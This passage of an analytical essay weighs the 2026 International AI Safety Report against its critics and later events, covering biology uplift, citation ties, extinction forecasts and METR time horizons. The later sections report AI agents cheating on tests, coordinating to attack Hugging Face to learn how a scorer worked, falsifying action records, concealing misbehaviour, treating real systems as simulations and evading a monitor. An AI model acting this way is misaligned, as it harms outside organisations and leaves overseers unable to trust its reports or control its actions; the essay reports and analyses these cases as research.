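Studies in real laboratories were even scarcer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very short or limited to ten participants or fewer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) calls it unclear whether AI models' good test scores mean real help for novices. Its own trial found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The trial came out too late for the 2026 edition,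 and its tasks were done on a computer, so it doesn't show whether AI helps novices with laboratory work.

One of the edition's most alarming findings is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI called its decision precautionary, and Anthropic said that its tests had found no definitive evidence that its model had reached the relevant threshold. A company can fail to rule out a danger because its model is dangerous or because its tests aren't good enough. The companies' caution was reasonable, but it shows only that they couldn't prove their models were safe.

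### What the asterisks show

In the 2026 edition's reference list, Bengio and colleagues use an asterisk to mark "industry-affiliated references", which are papers that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors are mostly from such companies. Critics who suspect the assessments of repeating the industry's claims can therefore count these references. The figures below count each reference once per section.

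| Section | References | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 81 | 18 | 22% |
| Loss of control | 81 | 14 | 17% |
| Unreliable systems | 97 | 16 | 16% |
| Fake content and crime | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Jobs | 54 | 3 | 6% |

The section on loss of control relies on company papers more than twice as heavily as the section on fake content and crime. This difference seems to support the critics, but the section on unreliable systems, which also covers present harms, has almost the same share of company papers as the one on loss of control. The section on cyberattacks has by far the highest share, although its evidence is among the strongest. This is probably because AI companies can see when a hacker uses their models, while researchers can study fake pornography or job losses without a company's help.

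However, the shares understate how much some findings depend on companies. In the part of the loss-of-control section on what AI systems can do, where most of the experiments are, 8 of the 28 references (29%) have an asterisk. The section on biological and chemical weapons cites one Anthropic document at least eight times, and that document is the only source given for the trial that found substantial uplift. Some papers published by companies also have no asterisk, including an Anthropic one in the loss-of-control section on whether AI can secretly underperform when it does research.

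The asterisk doesn't mark papers by the assessment's writers, either. At least 11 of the 81 references on loss of control were written or co-written by Bengio or a member of his writing group, nearly as many as come from companies. Specialists often cite themselves, and some of these papers help the sceptics. One is Prunkl's analysis of arguments against existential risk, and another, co-written by Kapoor, is about making tests of AI agents more rigorous. But both kinds of tie affect how independent the evidence is.

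Evidence from companies is a bigger problem when outsiders can't check it. For the finding that models often recognise tests, Bengio and colleagues cite outside evaluators as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a reader needn't trust either company. Biology results are harder to check, because companies report them in varying detail and sometimes withhold them to avoid helping an attacker. The critics' complaint about the evidence for uplift is therefore fair. But this doesn't mean the companies exaggerated, since OpenAI published one of the early trials that found little effect.

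### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

The most careful attack on the evidence comes from two contributors to the 2026 edition. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare a forecast of AI extinction to a forecast that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone who heard the second would ask for the evidence, and they think people forget to ask when the subject is AI. Their argument runs as follows:

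1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. If it relies on a probability, somebody has to explain where the probability came from.
2. It can't come from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. Extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are all too different to show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
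3. It can't come from theory. Astronomers know how the size of asteroids relates to how often they hit the earth, and can work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture. No accepted model does the same for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct answer wouldn't say whether people would lose control.
4. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But nobody has a record of predicting events like this one.
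5. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the fourth step with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put the risk from AI at 3%, and the median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph of the results. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the participants had different hunches but no special knowledge to share.

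They also argue that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record if that person exaggerated tiny risks. Suppose that one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except for never going below a floor of *ε*, here 1%. The two differ only on the small share of events, about *ε* of the total, that are less likely than the floor. On a standard scoring rule, the better forecaster's average advantage on those events is also about *ε*, so the advantage over all events is about *ε*². Luck swamps such a small difference until each has made roughly

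*N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million*

forecasts. Under another common rule, they would need about a trillion.

These enormous numbers depend on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and few questions concern rare events. A direct test is much easier. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and the forecasts are right, the probability that none of the events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So this test can catch a forecaster who habitually inflates small risks. But success with 300 other rare events, such as dam failures, would be little evidence of accuracy about AI. The argument therefore depends mainly on the lack of comparable cases, and that part of it is strong.

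Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode, dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and so can be given to any event, however unusual. This reply mostly misses their point. They argue that these particular estimates are too poorly supported for a government to use, and they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

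Narayanan and Kapoor's political premise is easier to challenge. Governments buy fighter jets without a reliable probability of war, and taxpayers who think war unlikely still have to pay. Officials can't avoid judging how likely a danger is, even if they never write down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk". They could defend this as a claim about direction, just as someone can know that icy roads cause crashes without knowing how many, but people who want restrictions can make the same kind of claim.

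Choosing the more sceptical forecasters wouldn't settle the policy question either. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of spending. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of arithmetic dangerous because almost any guess, multiplied by billions of lives, will produce a drastic policy. They would leave the guess out and choose policies that would do good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

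### Does this apply to reports without a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction. The three reports give no such estimates, so this argument doesn't refute them, but it applies to the 5% survey median that Bengio used in his own essay.

The 2026 edition largely follows their advice, though they may not have influenced it. They accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because people can check these and build up a track record. Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on such forecasts, although the same institute had run the tournament on extinction. Anyone can also check within a year or two whether the seven-month doubling time has continued.

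The 2026 glossary defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so anyone who calls loss of control a serious risk has some probability in mind, however vague. They still need to explain that judgement, even if they give no number. The 2026 section partly does this by setting out which conditions would have to hold and the evidence for each. The UN Panel did much less to explain its own warnings.

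Vague wording can also hide disagreement that numbers would expose, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still prefer words. Although they strongly disagree with the 2023 statement on extinction, they praise it as "admirably blunt" because it did not claim to measure the risk.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. It contrasts this view with treating AI as "a separate species" that might become superintelligent. Its thesis describes AI as it is now, predicts how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and recommends how people should treat it.

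The prediction depends on the different speeds of inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. A model can improve in months, but before using a product, a hospital has to test it, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. In slides on the essay, Narayanan points to a "big gap" between models and products, and says that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

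If AI spreads slowly, governments will have time to notice problems and correct them. That would weaken the evidence dilemma, which assumes that harm may occur before there is clear evidence of the risk. The argument works well for job losses or medical errors, which depend on many organisations adopting AI. It works less well for severe misuse, because a single attacker doesn't need other organisations to adopt AI. It also works less well for risks from AI agents inside AI companies, because those companies can adopt their own products immediately.

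*AI as Normal Technology* does address catastrophes, arguing that governments should rely mainly on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from shocks, and should make reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal". The 2026 edition of the report also has a section on resilience. The paper's thesis isn't a case against all regulation, since, as a review in the online journal Jotwell points out, it doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI does now, such as deepfakes and environmental damage.

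In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to correct their new supporters. Many people had become interested in their earlier essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might not have understood the essay, because its thesis had never depended on AI progress stalling. They also called their own worldview "almost tautological" and said that people who expect superintelligence find the opposing worldview equally obvious.

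Narayanan and Kapoor were honest to say that a weak model isn't evidence for their thesis, but then a strong one presumably isn't much evidence against it. Andreessen asked what would falsify the warnings about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor need to say what would falsify their thesis. The fairest test would be how quickly AI's effects spread and whether people keep control of AI as that happens. The 2026 LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be the case for some readers, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

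### When a lack of evidence isn't reassuring

People who worry about severe risks often reply that a lack of evidence of danger from a new technology isn't evidence that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late". The strength of the reply depends on whether evidence of a danger would have appeared by now.

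Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks a type of AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe system never causes alarm.

- If even a dangerous system would have had a 98% chance of looking harmless so far, a clean record lowers the estimate only to 9.8%.
- If researchers run a test that would expose a dangerous system four times out of five, and it finds nothing, the estimate drops to about 2%.
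- If dangerous systems can often recognise the test, so that 70% of them pass, the estimate drops only to about 7%.

The first case resembles loss of control in 2025. Systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities, so the fact that none had escaped control was almost no evidence about later ones. The third case shows why Bengio and colleagues emphasised models' ability to recognise tests. That ability makes a good test result less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

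The reply can't justify the 10%, though, and it would apply equally well to an alien invasion. A warning about AI therefore also needs positive evidence. By late 2025, the experiments had shown that training can produce unintended goals and that models can deceive people. These results made loss of control a more reasonable worry than an alien invasion, but they didn't show how likely it was.

The reply also fails if people use it to dismiss every reassuring result, since someone can always say that the next model will be different. The claim that the early uplift trials for biological weapons were out of date had some support, because newer models scored much higher on relevant tests. Without a measured change like that, a negative trial should make people less worried.

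The reply also can't show that a particular policy is worthwhile. Checking orders for synthetic DNA and improving disease surveillance would help even if AI never assisted an attacker, so a government needs little evidence about AI to justify them. Banning the open release of a model would certainly hurt everyone who would have used it, so a government would need better evidence than the 2026 edition contains to justify a ban.

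## What have events since publication shown?

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it can now be checked against a full year of later events. Much of what it says about the limits of AI agents is now outdated, while its warnings that safety tests are weak have been confirmed. The year's events have settled almost none of the disagreement about catastrophic risk.

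### How long a task can AI agents finish?

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" finish some coding tasks that would take a person half an hour. A year earlier the limit had been under ten minutes. They added that agents still failed at longer tasks and tended to lose track of their progress.

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, the organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

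*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the "50% time horizon" (the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time), and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The word "reliably" matters because a model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If *b* is 1, a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time can reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of half an hour or less. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure and the half hour in the 2026 edition could easily describe the same ability, so comparing the half hour with a later 50% horizon would exaggerate the progress since.

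In June 2026 METR (2026) tested a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got three very different results. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in it than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
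| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust and regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. But less than eleven months after GPT-5, even the lowest estimate is about five times GPT-5's horizon. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the trend that Bengio and colleagues cited, it would have reached about six and a half hours, which is within the confidence interval for the lowest estimate. So the trend hasn't stalled, though this one test can't show that it has sped up. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the horizon has been doubling every four months.

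However, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the gain that Bengio and colleagues reported was within the easier range, so their figure probably made 2025 look more impressive than it was, though the gain since then is harder to discount.

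### The gap between tests and work

All these tasks have answers that a computer can check. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results. Models kept improving on the checkable tasks but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both full editions of the International AI Safety Report, told reporters that this didn't surprise him.

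In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar point with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticizing forecasts of imminent superintelligence, not the risk assessments. Part of the difference must also come from real work being messier than a test, though messy work is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on AI.

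These results fit what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the gap between models and products, and the 2026 edition's warning of an "evaluation gap" between test scores and practical usefulness. A sceptic can fairly cite them against forecasters who base their timelines on benchmark scores, but not against Bengio and colleagues.

The 2026 edition also mentioned the more dramatic possibility that AI could accelerate progress by speeding up AI research. By the autumn METR was trying to measure this at Anthropic, and it reportedly concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. METR had also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026).

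Outsiders can't check the estimate of a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The possibility now has some evidence behind it, but it is the kind of unpublished company evidence that critics distrust.

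### The break-ins of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In less than a week these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

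The trouble started with tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the flag improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't set one up. Agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents.

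The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications. They were usually trying to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a shorter summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst cases he and his colleagues found, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

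That is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's models had hidden misbehaviour before. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour or tried to get another copy of itself to conceal it. The model later played a small part in the attack. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so obvious, because a company that catches clumsy cheating is more likely to catch something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

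### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and found a fourth incident in August. In all four, Claude models were doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models online, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

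The models did not all behave alike:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It attacked anyway, on the assumption that a company with the same name as the fictional target must be part of the exercise.
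- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake. When researchers reran the episode from various points, though, it usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less than the others.

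In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude had apparently mistaken its targets for part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

The best evidence for the change came from an experiment in which researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 episode, editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

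Bengio and colleagues had warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. Claude did the reverse and treated the real world as a test. Both problems make behaviour in tests a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It also admits that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

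### Did anyone lose control?

The incidents were not a loss of control by the 2026 edition's definition, because regaining control was neither extremely costly nor impossible. Many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down. OpenAI later deactivated the model mainly responsible. Anthropic's models each worked for 10 to 34 hours, and none kept running beyond its exercise. The affected companies had a lot to clean up, but people were able to stop the agents.

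The UN Panel's looser definition of loss of control depends on whether people can reliably constrain or stop a system. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A company can hardly constrain an attack it hasn't noticed, so a reader could reasonably count the incident as a brief loss of control under that definition.

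The 2026 edition also said that systems at the time could not combine the abilities needed for loss of control. That statement now needs revising, because the July agents showed many of those abilities together: they sustained a project for days, divided up the work, got into another company's systems and tampered with records. They did not stop anyone from taking countermeasures, and there is no sign that they pursued any goal beyond a passing score. There is now evidence from real systems, as well as from staged experiments, for the edition's second condition, a tendency to use such abilities harmfully.

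### Misconfigured tests and careless companies

A sceptic can explain the same events without a rogue AI. Companies told models to hack, ran them without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, left a way out, and weren't monitoring them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype it never intended to release. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* add that the test itself was partly to blame. One cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and argues that impossible tasks are a well-known cause of cheating. On this view, the events show failures of ordinary security and management, and talk of loss of control excuses the managers.

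Much of this is right. Anthropic itself says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned, and that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

But carelessness explains the agents' escape better than it explains what they did next. Many of the July agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, while at least one called it malicious and stayed away. The configuration mistake also can't explain a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

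Anthropic built a properly contained test, in which the behaviour should have disappeared if bad test design were the whole explanation. Mythos 5 still took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do to a real target. Still, the drop from 80% to 30% suggests that the problem lies partly in the model and that training can reduce it.

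The two explanations also overlap. The 2026 edition's third condition for loss of control is that people give AI systems enough access to do serious damage, and careless companies can do that. AI ethics researchers who want those companies held responsible can use these incidents as much as the safety community can.

The evidence on motive is also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period and the questions they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from what they published. They couldn't query the model behind most of the activity. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol. One AI reader described a plainly deceptive act too leniently. A writer at Planned Obsolescence who took part in the investigation called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought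 it might be the last. That is a personal judgement about the future, which the transcripts could not establish.

### What the critics can point to

The harms that the 2026 edition dropped or treated briefly have already led to lawsuits and new laws. In September 2025, while Bengio's team was preparing an edition without a section on copyright, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. California then passed a law requiring safeguards on companion chatbots, and a federal law had already made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent. More lawsuits and laws followed in 2026.

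These cases involve identifiable people and documented events, which is not yet true of an AI takeover, although a lawsuit is only an allegation and legislators sometimes respond to a panic. The cases support the complaint that the 2026 edition gives a misleading picture of what AI is already doing to people. They also give Bengio a partial reply to that complaint. He had argued that an assessment is most useful where governments don't know what to do, and legislators acted on these harms without much help from his report.

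Criminals have also continued to misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. These cases show that misuse happens, but not how common it is, because a company can count only what it catches. The 2026 edition had noted the same lack of systematic data on fraud and fake images.

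Anthropic's report covers biological misuse, among other areas. A blocked user has shown an interest in misuse, but not the skill or materials to carry it out. There is still no public record of a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, even the smallest and cheapest, as "High capability" in biological and chemical risk. As in 2025, this is a precaution and does not prove that a novice could make a weapon.

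On employment, Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall numbers but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and said economists disagreed about what would come next. Rising test scores don't resolve that disagreement. METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do most jobs, because its tasks are cleaner than real work and its human testers, like new hires, lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. Epoch's failure to find a model that met its standard suggests why employers might be slow to replace whole jobs. It is weaker evidence about hiring, since a firm can take on fewer juniors without replacing anyone. To check the claim properly, economists need several years of data comparing exposed occupations with similar ones that AI hardly affects.

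### Scoring the statements

The table covers only statements specific enough to check. "Overtaken" means a statement may have been accurate in late 2025 but no longer describes the best systems.

| Statement in the 2026 edition | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks | A 50% horizon of at least several hours by June 2026 | Overtaken |
| Agents fail at longer tasks and lose track of progress | Hacking runs of 10 to 34 hours, and a joint project lasting days | Overtaken for some tasks |
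| Combining the abilities needed for loss of control is beyond current systems | Agents combined several of them, but people stopped the agents | Partly overtaken |
| Test scores often overstate practical usefulness | No model met Epoch's standard for an employee | Borne out |
| Tests before release can miss dangers | Anthropic's checks missed the misalignment behind its break-ins | Borne out |
| AI could help novices make biological weapons | Continued precautions and no recorded mass-casualty attack | Not yet testable |
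| Automation might greatly reduce employment and wages, or new jobs might offset the losses | Too little time has passed | Not yet testable |
| Some experts consider human extinction plausible | Nothing that could confirm or refute it | Not yet testable |

When the edition was wrong about AI's abilities, it mostly described them as weaker than they soon became. This counts against the charge of alarmism, though descriptions of a fast-moving technology usually become outdated in this way. The warnings that came true were about testing, and the ones critics object to most are in the last rows of the table.

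### Why a quiet year proves so little

A year without extinction barely helps to decide between the AI experts and the skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38% respectively. Spread evenly over 78 years, those figures amount to about 1 chance in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 each year, so both groups would have been almost certain that humanity would survive 2026. Someone who began the year thinking that each group was equally likely to be right should end it giving the AI experts a 49.99% chance. Even if humanity got to 2100 unharmed, that figure would fall only to about 49.3%.

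So accelerationists can't cite one uneventful year, or even ten, as a refutation. The same reasoning is a problem for the people issuing the warnings, because a claim that no quiet year could refute gains no support when a quiet year passes.

Near misses are more informative, but they only help us choose between views that imply different probabilities for them. Suppose a sceptic who thought AI was nowhere near able to act dangerously on its own would have put the chance of anything like the July attack at 5%, and someone else put it at 50%. An observer who had found the two equally credible should now favour the second by ten to one.

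Another sceptic might have said all along that companies would be careless, that agents would cause expensive trouble, and that people would then shut them down. That sceptic could also have given the attack a 50% chance, so the attack doesn't help decide between this view and a belief in eventual catastrophe. To decide between them, researchers would need to see what happens when people try to regain control of a much more capable system.

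## Do the reports feed AI hype or draw attention away from present harms?

Both charges are claims about cause and effect. If the assessments feed AI hype, they lead people to overrate AI or put more money into it. If they distract from present harms, governments, funders or the public do less about those harms than they otherwise would. Comparing the text with the evidence isn't enough to establish either charge, because even an accurate report could have these effects and a careless one could have neither. Critics also have to show that the reports changed what people thought or did.

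### How a warning could help to sell AI

The argument about hype has three steps:

1. A warning implies power. If AI might overthrow its makers, it must be able to do remarkable things.
2. Power attracts money and deference. Investors want a share of it, while officials and journalists defer to the people who seem to understand it.
3. An official assessment adds authority. An investor may discount what a chief executive says about his own product, but not what a UN panel says about it.

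Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the seller's account of what a product can do but calls it frightening instead of wonderful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI and describes predictions of ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

By that standard, the UN Panel's account of AI's progress is more suspect than its warnings, and two passages could serve as company marketing. In the first, the panel calls AI the first technology to "compress adoption from decades into months". It notes that the internet took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. But these figures count different numbers of people, and ChatGPT was a website that people could open on the internet they already had. A fairer comparison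 uses the panel's own figure of more than a billion people using conversational AI every week by mid-2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. That is still very fast, but it took years rather than months. In the second passage, the panel describes the field as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems", without expressing any doubt that it will get there.

The United Nations panel's report gives a mixed view of AI, and much of it would not help sell the technology. It says that attackers could get popular coding agents to run harmful commands as much as 84% of the time by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. It also cites Danish data showing almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages, and notes that productivity gains are clearest for well-defined tasks.

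A warning can also shape the future without anyone lying, because how people talk about a technology affects what they build, fund and regulate. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers a test for such talk. He held that someone who honestly seeks agreement claims at once that the statement is true, that the speaker means it, and that it respects the norms of the discussion. He called it a strategic game when a speaker relies on status or a hidden agenda instead of a better argument.

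Company leaders who warn about their own products are easy to suspect of feeding hype, since they profit from it. The assessments are mainly open to criticism over whether their claims are true and how they use their authority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". An assessment that repeats such claims without saying how weak the support is makes them seem more credible than they are. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is more careful about this than the UN Panel.

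### Does money follow the warnings?

Investment in AI rose while people were warning about extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they see no sign that the warnings caused the increase. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and frightened other people at the same time.

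The dates support them on the assessments. That surge came before the interim report of May 2024, so no international assessment could have started it. Investors have since had another good reason to put money into AI. The leading AI companies' annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, according to the United Nations panel. The assessments could still have added a little to the boom, but nobody could detect a small effect in totals growing this fast.

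A sudden burst of warnings, like the one in September 2026, is a better test. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asks why Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk would all say that their companies' technology might be too dangerous. She raises the possibility that it was hype to attract investors, but acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen in the preceding days. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings worked as hype, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence and private investors may react differently from the stock market.

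Lennard puts more weight on a different charge, that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But the warnings also followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face, which is another explanation for their timing. The opposition she describes developed during three years of extinction warnings, which suggests that those warnings weren't very effective at distracting people from known harms.

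Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), focuses more on deference to the people who build AI. On the BBC's Newsnight, Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that people assume the makers of a technology know best and hardly ask where their claims come from.

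Ball is right that the presenter should have asked where the 10% came from, the same question that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ask. But his essay's standfirst goes too far in calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry has given the story a much bigger audience, but it didn't invent it. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include ones from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely.

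Both essays are about company leaders and their employees, not the assessments. They bear on the assessments only if official reports repeat the executives' claims or make people more willing to believe them. A good assessment should help with the deference Ball describes. A presenter who had read the loss-of-control section in the 2026 edition would have known that experts disagree, though she wouldn't have learned it from the executive summary.

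António Guterres tried to give the UN Panel authority by calling it "an authoritative reference point" that would help the world separate "science from slop" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Anybody can borrow that authority, including a company that wants to look powerful and a campaigner who wants to restrict that company. Researchers could test whether the authority makes AI more attractive to investors by showing some investors a warning from a chief executive and others the same warning from the UN. The clearest link between warnings and money so far is Canada and Germany's commitment of up to C$300 million to LawZero, for an alternative to the AI companies' products.

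### One report, several headlines

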